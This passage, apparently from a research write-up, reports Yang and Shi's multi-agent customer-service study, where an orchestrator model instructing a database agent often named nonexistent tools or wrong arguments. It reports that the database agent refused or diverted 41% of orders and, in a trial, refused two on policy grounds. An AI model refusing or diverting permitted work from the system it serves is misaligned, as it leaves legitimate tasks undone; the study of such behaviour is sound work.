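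Yang and Shi's customer-service system shows this with real agents. The orchestrator and the database agent ran on the same model, but the orchestrator had to instruct the database agent to change records without seeing the tool definitions. Of its 2,744 instructions, 13% named a tool that didn't exist and 19% used argument names the tool didn't accept. The database agent corrected these, and it refused or diverted another 41%. Only 25% went through exactly as written.

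When Yang and Shi showed the orchestrator the definitions in a small trial, 13 of 18 orders went through unchanged. In two of the other five, the database agent refused on policy grounds to carry out an order from another copy of the same model.
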